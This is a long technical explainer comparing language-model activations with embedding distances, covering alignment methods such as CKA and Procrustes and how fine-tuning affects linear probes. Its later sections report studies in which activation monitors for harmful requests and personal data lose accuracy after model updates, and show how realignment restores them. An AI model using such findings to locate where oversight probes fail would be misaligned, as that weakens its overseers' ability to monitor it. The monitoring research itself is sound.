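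The gradient method classified 87 per cent of model pairs correctly, compared with 70 per cent for a method that compares only generated text and 72 per cent for one that compares the probabilities models give to fixed texts. Since there were two unrelated pairs for every related one, always answering "unrelated" would score about 67 per cent. Much of the gradient method's lead depends on where each method draws the line between related and unrelated. Another score avoids that problem by measuring how often a method rates a related pair above an unrelated one. The gradient method scored 0.906 on this measure, the text method 0.893 and the probability method 0.891, so outputs alone did nearly as well at showing which models are related. The study used gradients rather than distances between activations, so it shows only indirectly what reading activations would add.

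The best models with public weights are some months behind the closed ones. How many months depends on what one measures:

| Source | What it compares | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | Benchmark scores, 3 December 2026 | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 177 days (Amazon Ergo) |
| UK government's AI institute, in Semafor | Hacking and other cyber skills, August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
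| Barry | Cyber skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap between open and closed models at 8 points on its index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open one matching it. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* give the cyber figures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

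Researchers can read the activations of open models that are about as capable as the best closed models of the previous spring or summer.

### Inside the laboratory

The developer of a closed model has the same access to it that outsiders have to an open-weight model, and can also study earlier versions saved during training and models the company never releases. The developer can compare a model's activations before and after a round of training, which outsiders can do only when the weights of both versions are public.

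A developer can share some of this access with an outside evaluator under contract, and a regulator may be able to demand it. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model it is evaluating, through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The article doesn't mention activations, but "other technical means" seems broad enough to cover them. Source code alone would not be enough, because activations depend on the weights.

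### What storage and computing cost

Even people who have the weights may hesitate over the amount of data. Take a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, and store each number in two bytes:

32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 262,144 bytes, or about 262 kB per token

The full set of activations for a text of 1,000 tokens takes up 262 MB. The default vector for the same text from voyage-4, one of the embedding models Anthropic refers customers to, has 1,024 four-byte numbers and takes up about 4 kB. The activations are 64,000 times as large.

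Few studies need the full set. A researcher usually keeps a few layers, and either one token's activation or the average over the tokens, and that changes the comparison completely:

| What the researcher keeps | One text of 1,000 tokens | 100,000 such texts |
|---|---|---|
| Every token at all 32 layers | 262 MB | 26 TB |
| Every token at one layer | 8.2 MB | 819 GB |
| One vector at each of 32 layers | 262 kB | 26 GB |
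| One vector at one layer | 8.2 kB | 819 MB |
| One voyage-4 embedding | 4.1 kB | 410 MB |

One vector from one layer takes only twice the space of the embedding, and less than a default vector from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, whose 3,072 numbers fill about 12 kB at four bytes each. A researcher who only wants distances can compute them during the run and discard the activations.

Saving only some of the activations requires knowing which layer and which tokens to keep, and finding out means trying many of them. A sensible approach is to save all the activations for a few hundred texts, use those to choose a layer, and then save only that layer for the rest. The full activations for 300 texts of 1,000 tokens each would take about 79 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop's drive.

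Running the model is a bigger obstacle than storing the results. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take 16 GB, which fits on a single good graphics card. The largest models in the study by Wang and colleagues have 72 billion parameters and need 144 GB for their weights alone. Most of the best open-weight models are even larger.

Embedding texts is far cheaper than sending them to a model such as GPT-6.1 Sol. At the rates OpenAI gives, embedding 100,000 texts of 1,000 tokens would cost about $2 with its small embedding model and $13 with its large one. Sending the same texts to GPT-6.1 Sol would cost $200 at the input price in OpenAI's changelog, plus the cost of its answers. This is a good practical reason to start with embeddings for someone with a small budget and many texts.

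### Does limited access make embeddings the better evidence?

Researchers outside OpenAI can't read GPT-6 Astra's activations, so they have to use something else to study it. Their lack of access doesn't show whether embedding distances are good evidence about the model's representations. It also isn't a reason for OpenAI's staff, or anyone studying an open model, to prefer embedding distances, because they can read the activations directly.

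Activations can be clearly the better source when people have both. In *When Entropy Is Not Enough*, Ren, Wen and colleagues (2026) predict how long a model's answer will be before the model writes it, so that a server can group answers of similar length. Older methods give the prompt to a separate small language model, DistilBERT. Their method uses the target model's own last-layer activations for the prompt, which adds very little time or memory. On each of four open models, its average error was less than half that of the better of two DistilBERT methods. The methods also differ in training and in how they combine tokens, so not all of the improvement comes from the activations. Still, an answer's length depends on the habits of the model that writes it, so it makes sense that this model's activations help predict it.

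A serious objection is that most people use closed models, and what researchers find inside open ones may not hold for those. The lag of a few months measures capability, and two models with equal scores can differ a great deal inside, so a short lag does not answer the objection. The models researchers examine are also much weaker than the best ones available. Wang and colleagues used models from 2022 to 2025, and Ren, Wen and colleagues used models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. A result that holds across many model families and sizes is more likely to carry over to closed models than a result from one small Llama, but nobody outside the laboratories can confirm that it does.

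Findings from Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek may not hold for Claude, but the same doubt applies at least as strongly to embedding distances, which also come from a different model. Claude may not arrange texts the way voyage-4 does. With an open model, a researcher can at least check how often the embedding distances agree with the real activations. For a closed model, the evidence from the model itself is its answers, and sometimes their probabilities.

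## Why can activations from two models not be compared directly?

Activations from different models have no common format. For example, Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with activations of 4,096 numbers, while Google's Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers with activations of 3,584. An embedding model gives every text the same kind of vector, whichever language model is being studied, so some researchers use embedding distances even when they could read the activations.

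### Vectors, layers and tokens that don't match

A cosine compares two vectors position by position, so they must have the same length. A Llama activation has 4,096 numbers and a Gemma activation has 3,584, so no cosine can be computed between them. Equal lengths would not help much. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) uses Qwen2.5-7B, whose activations have 3,584 numbers like Gemma's, but the same position can stand for quite different things in the two models, just as it can in two different embedding models.

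Layers don't pair up either. Layer 32 is the last in Llama-3.1-8B, but ten more follow it in Gemma-2-9B.

Models also split text differently. One tokenizer might split "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness", while another splits it into "unhapp" and "iness". Gorbett and Jana pair each token with the first token in the other model that ends at the same character or later. Their rule would pair "un" with "unhapp", although the activation for "unhapp" draws on four more letters. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing one vector per text, such as the last token's activation or an average of the token activations.

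### Coordinates that training leaves open

Even two models with the same vector length, layers and tokenizer can have activations that don't match. Suppose that models A and B use vectors of only two numbers, and that B has the same arrangement of texts as A, turned by 90 degrees:

| Text | Model A | Model B | Cosine between the two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
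| Restaurant review | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 |
| Tax form | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 |

The two models agree on all the distances between the texts, although the zeros suggest that they represent every text in unrelated ways. Within each model, the cosine is 0.8 between the bread recipe and the review, 0.6 between the review and the tax form, and 0 between the recipe and the tax form. B's vector for the recipe is nevertheless identical to A's vector for the tax form.

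A probe trained on A would fail on B for the same reason. Suppose it detects texts about food by checking whether the first number is above 0.5. It flags the recipe and the review in A but nothing in B, where the first numbers are 0, −0.6 and −1. B has the same information in its second number, which is 1, 0.8 and 0 for the three texts.

Real models have the same freedom. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that one can rotate all the activations of a transformer, the standard design for language models, without changing its output for any text. The method has four steps:

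1. Multiply every token's starting vector by a rotation matrix Q.
2. Change the weights that read the vector in each layer, so that they first undo Q.
3. Change the weights that produce each layer's results, so that they apply Q again before the layer adds those results to the vector.
4. Change the final weights, which turn the last activation into token scores, so that they undo Q.

The model also rescales each vector to a standard length, but the rotation still works because it doesn't change a vector's length. Some models use a slightly different rescaling, which Ashkboos and colleagues first convert to this form. *ARO* (2026) emphasizes that the same rotation must be applied throughout the network, from the starting vectors to the final weights.

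For every such model, there are therefore infinitely many others that give the same outputs but have different activations. The training objective depends only on a model's outputs, so all of these models score equally well on it.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, looked for this effect in nine copies of Pythia-70m, a very small language model, that differ only in the random seed used for training. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a learned dictionary, on one copy and tested it on the others. A score of 1 means the activations are rebuilt perfectly, and 0 means the result is no better than always guessing the average activation. The autoencoder's average scores on the other copies ranged from 0.75 down to −2.11 at different points in the network, and were negative in all the later layers. After McCann fitted one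 rotation per pair of copies at each point, the scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

McCann also reports that the fitted rotations look just like random ones, but this is weaker evidence. Where activations vary in only a few directions, the data hardly constrain the rest of the rotation, so it could look random whatever the models had learned. The recovery of the scores doesn't have this weakness, but it comes from models with only 70 million parameters.

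The coordinates are also not entirely arbitrary. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) explains that no direction is special before training, but that training makes certain coordinates stand out. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) reports that researchers attribute this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, whose updates depend on the choice of axes. The "rogue dimensions" that Timkey and van Schijndel found are examples of such coordinates. But the same coordinates need not stand out in every model. McCann tested whether the copies of Pythia-70m differed only in the order of their coordinates, and found that reordering explained almost none of the difference.

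### One model has many internal distances

A researcher who studies only one model doesn't need to match coordinates across models, but still has to choose a layer, tokens and a prompt, because the distance between two texts depends on all three.

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, show that a text's nearest neighbours depend on the layer. They ran 2,048 web texts through 24 open-weight models and took the last token's activation at every layer. At each layer, they then found the ten other texts with the closest activations to each text. For a text about training for ice climbing, the ten neighbours at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and the ten at layer 30 had no text in common.

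Different models agreed much better. Llama's layer 10 shared seven of the ten neighbours with layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and Llama's layer 30 shared six with Gemma's layer 40. Two random lists of ten would share about 0.05 texts on average. Across all pairs of models, layers at similar relative depths shared more neighbours than other layers did. The depths match only roughly, since layer 10 is 31 per cent of the way through Llama and layer 20 is 48 per cent of the way through Gemma.

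Models can agree on a text's nearest neighbours even when those neighbours aren't related in meaning. Many of the texts near the ice-climbing article in the earlier layers ended by inviting readers to follow someone on Twitter, and that ending could easily dominate the last token's activation. When Wolfram and Schein used random strings of characters instead of web texts, early and late layers mostly grouped strings that ended in the same characters. The models still agreed in those layers, but agreement was no longer strongest between layers at matching depths.

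Neighbours don't change at an even rate from layer to layer. Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, measured the change with

retention = (neighbours in both layers) / (neighbours in either layer)

In six ordinary language models, average retention between adjacent layers was 0.12 higher in the last third of the network than in the first third. In 13 embedding models with attention in both directions, the difference was only 0.015. In an ordinary language model, the choice between layers 5 and 6 may therefore matter more than the choice between layers 28 and 29.

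For tasks that depend on meaning, the last layer is often a poor choice. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used each layer of several language models as an embedding model on 32 tasks from the MTEB benchmark. An earlier layer beat the last in nearly every task, by 2 to 16 per cent on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. Part of that advantage comes from comparing the best of many layers with a single fixed one, but this wouldn't explain why the best layers tend to be near the middle. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews other studies with similar results, including one of multilingual models in which the match between languages peaked about three-quarters of the way through the layers.

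A plausible explanation is that the last layers specialize in predicting the next token. Skean and colleagues found supporting evidence in image models. Four of the five they tested kept improving up to the last layer. The fifth, AIM, also did best in its middle layers, and it learns to predict the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next token.

The choice of tokens can matter even more than the choice of layer. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, averaged the activations of all the tokens in short inputs and got a cosine of about 1.000 for almost any pair of words. The first token caused this, because its activation was huge whatever the words were. Suppose two inputs have two tokens each, with activations (100, 0) and (0, 1) in the first input and (100, 0) and (0, −1) in the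 second. The averages are (50, 0.5) and (50, −0.5), with a cosine of 0.9998. Without the first token, the cosine is −1. Cárdenas Piepereit left out the first token from then on.

The prompt also changes the distance, because a token's activations depend on the tokens before it. If a researcher puts "Is this true?" before a sentence, the activations for all the words in the sentence can change. If the question comes after the sentence, those activations stay the same in most language models, but the last token of the prompt becomes the question mark, so neither version is neutral.

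Embedding models involve the same choices, but their developers have already made most of them, which is convenient and makes results from different studies easier to compare. However, these choices don't necessarily correspond to any particular layer or token in the target model.

### Comparing arrangements instead of coordinates

In the example with the recipe and the tax form, models A and B had different coordinates but the same distances. Researchers can therefore compute a similarity matrix for each model and compare the matrices. Both matrices have one row and one column per text, even if the models' activations differ in length. There are three common ways to make this comparison.

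*Representational similarity analysis* correlates the entries of the two matrices. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations of models A and B for text i, it computes

RSA = correlation of cos(aᵢ, aⱼ) with cos(bᵢ, bⱼ), over all pairs of different texts

A correlation ignores the overall level and spread of the similarities. A model with cosines of 0.98, 0.96 and 0.90 would correlate perfectly with A's 0.8, 0.6 and 0, although its vectors are much closer together. Because most pairs in a large collection are unrelated, the correlation mainly reflects how the models arrange unrelated texts.

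*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, starts from a table X with one row per text, which holds model A's activations minus their average, and a table Y with the same for model B. The usual linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. This amounts to listing the dot products between all texts in each model and taking the cosine of the two lists. CKA ignores rotations, overall scale and any vector that a model adds to every text. Directions in which the activations vary little hardly affect it.

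*Nearest-neighbour overlap* is the measure that Wolfram and Schein used. If N_A(x) and N_B(x) are the sets of the k texts closest to text x in each model, then

overlap = average over all texts x of |N_A(x) ∩ N_B(x)| / k

where the vertical bars count the texts in both sets. The overlap ignores how close the neighbours are, their order, and everything beyond the first k.

The three measures can disagree. Suppose model C is model A with the first number in every vector multiplied by ten, which crudely imitates a rogue dimension. Its vectors are (10, 0), (8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The cosine between the recipe and the review rises from 0.8 to 0.997, and that between the review and the tax form falls from 0.6 to 0.07.

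| Measure | A and B (turned) | A and C (stretched) |
|---|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis | 1 | 0.74 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.96 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap (k = 1) | 1 | 1 |

All three measures correctly treat the turned model as identical to A, but they give different answers for the stretched one.

Large coordinates can distort comparisons of real models much more. Cárdenas Piepereit compared the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base, two small models with different designs, before and after training. Linear CKA was 0.81 to 0.82 for untrained versions with random weights and 0.013 to 0.015 for the trained models. Nearest-neighbour overlap rose with training, from 0.05–0.06 to 0.18–0.30. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the CKA result to a few coordinates with very large values, which dominate more after training. The test covered one pair of models and 24 pairs of concepts,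 so the exact numbers don't mean much, but the result is a good reason not to rely on CKA alone.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that overlap can depend on how many texts are in the collection, and that larger models can get higher CKA scores just because of their size.

A baseline helps with any of these measures. Zhou and colleagues compared small models that had each learned a single language, giving one model sentences and the other their translations. With one way of averaging the tokens, CKA was 0.78 at the last layer. When they shuffled the translations, it was 0.17, so only the part above 0.17 is evidence that the models arrange meanings alike. A plain average gave 0.72 for the matched sentences, and a word-by-word comparison gave 0.38, so a CKA score is also hard to interpret without knowing how the tokens were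 combined.

None of these measures shows whether one model could use the other's activations. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* by stitching models together, which meant connecting the early layers of one small model to the later layers of another through a trained linear map. They then measured how well the combination predicted text. For two kinds of model that differed in one internal function, stitching worked better in one direction than the other. CKA could not have revealed this because it gives the same score in both directions.

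### Turning one model onto another

The other approach is to find the rotation between two models and undo it. If X and Y hold the two models' activations for the same texts, the Procrustes rotation is the rotation or reflection R that makes

‖XR − Y‖

as small as possible. A standard matrix calculation gives the answer directly. In the example, R is a quarter turn. Turning B's vectors back by 90 degrees puts each one exactly on A's vector for the same text, so the cosines between the models become 1 and the food probe flags the recipe and the review again.

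Zhou and colleagues fitted such a rotation to their single-language models, using sentences and their translations. A single rotation was enough to align one model's activations with another's. More flexible maps came closer to the target activations on average but were worse at finding a sentence's translation among the other model's activations, because they didn't preserve the angles between sentences' activations.

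In a stronger test, Zhou and colleagues put a rotated activation from the English model into the German one while it was completing a factual sentence. The German model usually then gave the English model's answer. Cárdenas Piepereit ran a similar test with a small neural network in place of the rotation, which had a measurable effect in only one of three pairs of models. Both failures involved putting activations into Mistral-7B, even though the network had matched activations to that model's about as well as in the successful pair, so a good geometric match doesn't guarantee that one model's activations will work in another.

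*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists what the standard Procrustes method requires: vectors with the same number of entries, a relationship that a rotation can capture, and a way to match items between the models. The first requirement is easy to relax. *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) mapped activations from nine models, with 128 to 4,096 entries each, into the 5,120-entry space of a larger model, using the same 26,074 texts for all of them.

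A rotation of vectors of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million adjustable values, so with only a few hundred texts, it can fit accidental patterns. Researchers therefore need to test it on texts they didn't use to fit it.

Researchers can also drop the restriction to rotations and fit any linear map, which may stretch some directions and shrink others. Gorbett and Jana fitted such a map between the last layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. They then used Llama's final weights to choose tokens based on Qwen's mapped activations. On 100 multiple-choice questions, this combination scored 68 and 70 per cent in two experiments, compared with 70 per cent for Qwen alone and 58 per cent for Llama alone. Across 23 pairs of larger models, the method produced good text mainly when the two tokenizers split text similarly.

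Gorbett and Jana got zero accuracy when they mapped activations from layers up to three-quarters of the way through the model, but this doesn't establish their conclusion that the two models are linearly compatible only in their last one or two layers. They passed the mapped activations straight to the final weights, which are trained to work on last-layer activations, and Llama's own middle-layer activations might well have failed there too. Wolfram and Schein found that neighbours agree about as well in the middle layers as elsewhere, which also counts against the conclusion, although such agreement doesn't prove that a linear map exists.

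### What these methods still need

Raw activations should not be compared directly when their formats differ, but that is a poor reason to prefer embedding distances if the weights of both models are available. Researchers can compare similarity matrices instead, which handles differences in vector length and arbitrary coordinates. Using one vector per text avoids most of the problems caused by different tokenizers, and comparing every layer of one model with every layer of the other shows which layers correspond. Researchers still have to choose the tokens and the prompt, and both choices may affect the results.

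All of these methods also need activations from both models for the same or matching texts. Someone with Llama's activations but not GPT-6 Astra's can't compute the second similarity matrix or fit a rotation. An embedding model's distances between prompts can't replace the missing matrix, because they don't depend on the target model.

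## What does fine-tuning do to activations, and what does an embedding distance miss?

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original is much easier than comparing Llama with Gemma. The two versions have the same vector length, the same layers and usually the same tokenizer, so a researcher can subtract one activation from the other, or apply a probe trained on the original to the new version. But fine-tuning changes the activations, and how much of a problem this is depends on how they change.

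### Turned, rearranged or lost

Take the bread recipe, the restaurant review and the tax form again, with the probe that flags a text as being about food when its first number is above 0.5. Here are three invented outcomes of fine-tuning:

| What fine-tuning does | Recipe | Review | Tax form | Old probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) | works | works |
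| Turns the coordinates | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−1, 0) | flags nothing | works |
| Changes the arrangement | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) | works | works |
| Loses information | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | misses the review | fails |

The turned version is the same as model B in the earlier example. The old probe fails on it, but a new probe that reads the second number works perfectly.

Before the arrangement changes, the review is closer to the recipe (cosine 0.8) than to the tax form (0.6). Afterward, it is closer to the tax form. The old probe still classifies the review the same way, because the review's first number is still above 0.5. A larger move could have pushed that number below 0.5, and then the old probe would have failed too.

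When information is lost, the review and the tax form have the same vector. No probe can flag one without flagging the other.

A probe that still works after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the arrangement of activations is unchanged, and a probe can stop working even if the model hasn't lost anything.

Realignment lets a researcher reuse an old probe without the labelled texts that refitting requires. The researcher runs the same unlabelled texts through both versions of the model, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. This can undo a rotation or stretching of the activations, but it cannot recover information they no longer contain.

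### Probes that stop working

The most severe probe failures come from very small models. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained eight-layer models with 256-dimensional activations on stories made from templates, then fitted probes to the activations. The probes' performance fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training in all three runs. The probes also failed when Dingeto moved them between models that differed only in their random seed.

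Dingeto then fitted an affine map (a linear map plus a fixed shift) to about 7,000 pairs of activations. The map restored the probes in all nine cases, apparently three later versions of a model and six pairs of models with different seeds, so the information was still there. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. Recovering nearly all of it took further changes, such as stretching, in 16 to 64 directions, so the arrangement of the activations had changed along with their coordinates. The rotation and stretching results cover three pairs, only one of which was a model and its own later version.

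Ordinary updates to finished models do less damage, but they still break many probes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, and unsafe prompts mixed with harmless ones that look similar. Duan scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe rates a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

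The 2,520 tests covered two main types of update: quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory, and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. After quantization, about 2 per cent of probes lost 0.05 or more in AUC, and none became unusable, which Duan defined as an AUC below 0.70. After LoRA, 43 per cent lost at least that much, and about one in seven became unusable. When LoRA was applied to a model already quantized to four bits, 54 per cent lost at least that much.

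In these failures, the information also seemed to have moved rather than been lost. In a check of 42 cases, new probes trained on the updated model recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUC. Realignment without labels repaired all 111 cases that needed it. A case counted as repaired if it recovered only half of the loss or got back above 0.70, but the typical result was much better. Probes for personal data, the worst affected, returned to their original AUC of about 0.86.

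### Information that a new probe cannot find

Refitting the probes doesn't always help. In another experiment, Dingeto gave Pythia-160M, a small language model, an extra training objective that kept certain words in the recent text readable from its activations. Dingeto then removed that objective, continued ordinary training, and fitted new probes at each stage.

| Ordinary training steps | Detecting whether a word is present (AUC) | Naming the word eight tokens back (accuracy) |
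|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 250 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| 2,000 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| Model without the extra objective, after 2,000 | 0.77 | 0.14 |

Linear probes could no longer recover most of the extra information after 250 steps, probably because the model didn't need it to predict text and so nothing in ordinary training preserved it. Probe scores for words outside the extra objective barely changed over the same steps (0.81 to 0.80). Some of the extra information may have survived in a form that linear probes can't detect. Each result comes from a single run.

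Information can also disappear while the model's behaviour stays the same. Dingeto trained small models so that each activation moved closer to a reconstruction of itself. This removed readable details of the stories at every strength tested, and new probes failed as well, but the models predicted text as accurately as before.

### Probes that keep working

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that probes can still work after fine-tuning. The study used four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each had two successors, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model distilled by DeepSeek. DeepSeek did this by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with the larger DeepSeek-R1.

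Tsatsos trained probes on 450 prompts from XSTest, a set that pairs harmless and harmful requests with similar wording, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". The probes were always tested on types of prompt left out of their training data. On the base models, their AUC was 0.88 to 0.93. When the same probes were applied unchanged to the successors, the AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. On a separate set of prompts, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. These averages are somewhat uncertain, and for one distilled model the data can't rule out a loss of about 0.045.

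The activations had changed a good deal all the same. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. In an idealized case where only this angle matters, a probe keeps a share of the separation between the two groups equal to the cosine of the angle. For the distilled models that would be 82 to 86 per cent, but the probes kept 88 to 98 per cent. A plausible explanation is that a linear probe computes

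score = w · x + b

where x is the activation, w the probe's weights and b a constant. Any movement of x at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged, so part of the turn may have been in directions that the probe doesn't read.

The same formula shows how a probe can keep its AUC and still become less useful. If fine-tuning adds the same vector v to every activation, every score changes by w · v. The prompts stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change, but the threshold would have to move by the same amount to give the same results. Something like this may have happened in the distilled models. At their original threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless but alarming prompts in the base models, and 38 to 68 per cent in the distilled ones.

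### Where in the prompt the change happens

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared probes at different places in prompts that presented a German text and asked whether a human or an AI had written it. The study used six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions, which had been trained further to act as assistants. Laubrock measured performance by d′, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by their spread. A d′ of 0 is chance level, 1 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.76, and 2 to about 0.92.

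Moving the probes between the two versions lowered d′ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth when the probes read the average activation over the text itself. When they read the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms, the move lowered d′ by an average of 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers.

Two things weaken the result for the text. Many of the probes had reached the highest measurable score, which could hide a loss. Laubrock also rescaled each version's activations separately before applying the probe, which removes any overall shift and makes the test easier. Still, on short chat messages, where scores were well below the maximum, the largest loss in any model was only 0.16.

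At the last token, some information was harder to recover after post-training, even with a new probe. In four of the six model families, probes trained and tested on the post-trained model did worse on at least one type of text than probes trained and tested on the base model. The largest drop was 0.90 d′, in Gemma 3 4B.

Laubrock also tested the difference between positions by intervention, copying activations from one version into the other. These are the results for Apertus, an open model with 32 layers, when it judged textbook summaries and Laubrock exchanged activations at layer 16:

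| Version | d′ of its answers |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.43 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −0.04 |
| Fine-tuned, with the base model's activations for the text | −0.11 |
| Fine-tuned, with the base model's activations for the question after the text | 0.41 |

Replacing the activations for the question restored almost all of the base model's performance, while replacing those for the text restored none of it. The same pattern held in OLMo 2, the other model tested this way. In the lower layers of Apertus, however, the text's activations accounted for part of the difference, so fine-tuning had changed them somewhat.

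### Why some probes fail and others survive

The results from Duan and Tsatsos seem to conflict sharply. Light fine-tuning with LoRA broke many probes, while distillation on 800,000 examples broke almost none. The length of training can't explain the difference, because the longer training broke fewer probes.

The two studies differ partly because their probes detect different things. One of Duan's four probes used XSTest, the same prompts that Tsatsos used, and it was by far the most stable. Across all updates, it lost 0.05 or more in 8 per cent of tests, compared with 57 per cent for the personal-data probe. Even if fine-tuning caused all the XSTest losses, they would make up only about 12 per cent of the fine-tuning tests on XSTest, so the two studies mostly agree on the same prompts. The personal-data probe may be fragile because it detects small details in the text, and because some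 of the fine-tuning trained the models to remove such details.

Token position probably accounts for some of the rest. Duan read the last token of a prompt in chat format, just before the answer, where Laubrock found the largest losses. Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of the plain prompt. In a small check of 12 cases, Duan also found that AUC fell more on the response side (by 0.08) than on the prompt side (by 0.03).

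The choice of layer matters too. Tsatsos picked a layer where the two groups of prompts were easy to separate, while Duan combined results from six fixed layers. No simple rule tells us which layers are safe. Laubrock found that losses at the last token grew with depth, but for LoRA on compressed models, Duan found the worst losses in the middle layers. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of four models on translation, question answering and sentiment. The task information they could decode changed mostly in the later layers. The layers that changed most were generally not those that mattered most for the task, so a large change in activations doesn't necessarily mean a large change in behaviour.

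The collapse to near chance in Dingeto's study probably has more to do with model size and stage of training. Dingeto's models were tiny and still in training, while the other probe studies started from pretrained models with billions of parameters. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed attention patterns far more in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model than in a 7-billion-parameter one, though the two models also belong to different generations.

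### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The kind of training may also matter. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it writes its own answers and gets a reward for those that pass an automatic check, such as matching the known result of a maths problem. Chan and colleagues, who built the embedding models from reasoning models described earlier, also compared how the two methods change activations.

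Chan and colleagues mainly compared three related models with 1.5 billion parameters each. These were a Qwen maths model, a DeepSeek reasoning model made from it by supervised fine-tuning, and a model NVIDIA made by giving the DeepSeek model a long course of reinforcement learning. The researchers ran written-out reasoning through all three and compared the activations of individual tokens at each layer.

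Supervised fine-tuning changed both the overall arrangement of the space and the local neighbourhoods. CKA, which mainly reflects the overall arrangement, fell clearly. For each token's five nearest neighbours, the number found in both models divided by the number found in either was 0.05, so the models shared roughly one neighbour in ten. Reinforcement learning largely preserved the overall arrangement, and CKA stayed high, but many of the closest neighbours changed. The neighbour score was 0.46, or roughly three shared neighbours in five.

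It's hard to say how much of this difference comes from the method, because the two rounds of training also used different data and started from different models. The detailed comparison also uses just one pair of models for each method. Tsatsos has some supporting evidence from checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had cosine similarities of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models, and the probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. But Tsatsos left those checkpoints out of the main study because they had barely changed. They can't show whether a probe would still work after reinforcement learning had changed a model substantially.

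The two studies' results on distillation are also in tension. The supervised pair that Chan and colleagues studied is a small relative of one of Tsatsos's pairs, and a probe for news topics transferred less well across it than across the reinforcement-learning pair. The models differ in size and the probes detect different things, which may explain this. Either way, the geometric results don't conflict, because a text's nearest neighbours can change while one particular boundary keeps working, as with the restaurant review in the table.

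### Building an embedding model from the fine-tuned model

One way to get an outside measure that reflects a fine-tuned model is to build an embedding model from it. This helps only to a limited extent, because contrastive training can erase the differences that the measure should show.

Chan and colleagues converted all three models into embedding models with the same training recipe. The model trained by reinforcement learning and its predecessor became more alike in their coordinates and overall shape. Most of this happened in the first 200 of 781 training steps. Their local neighbourhoods did not become more alike:

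| Models compared | 5 nearest, before conversion | 5 nearest, after | 50 nearest, before | 50 nearest, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after supervised fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Before and after reinforcement learning | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

As with the larger Qwen pair described earlier, the benchmark scores of the reinforcement-learning pair (46.19 and 46.25) give no hint of these differences.

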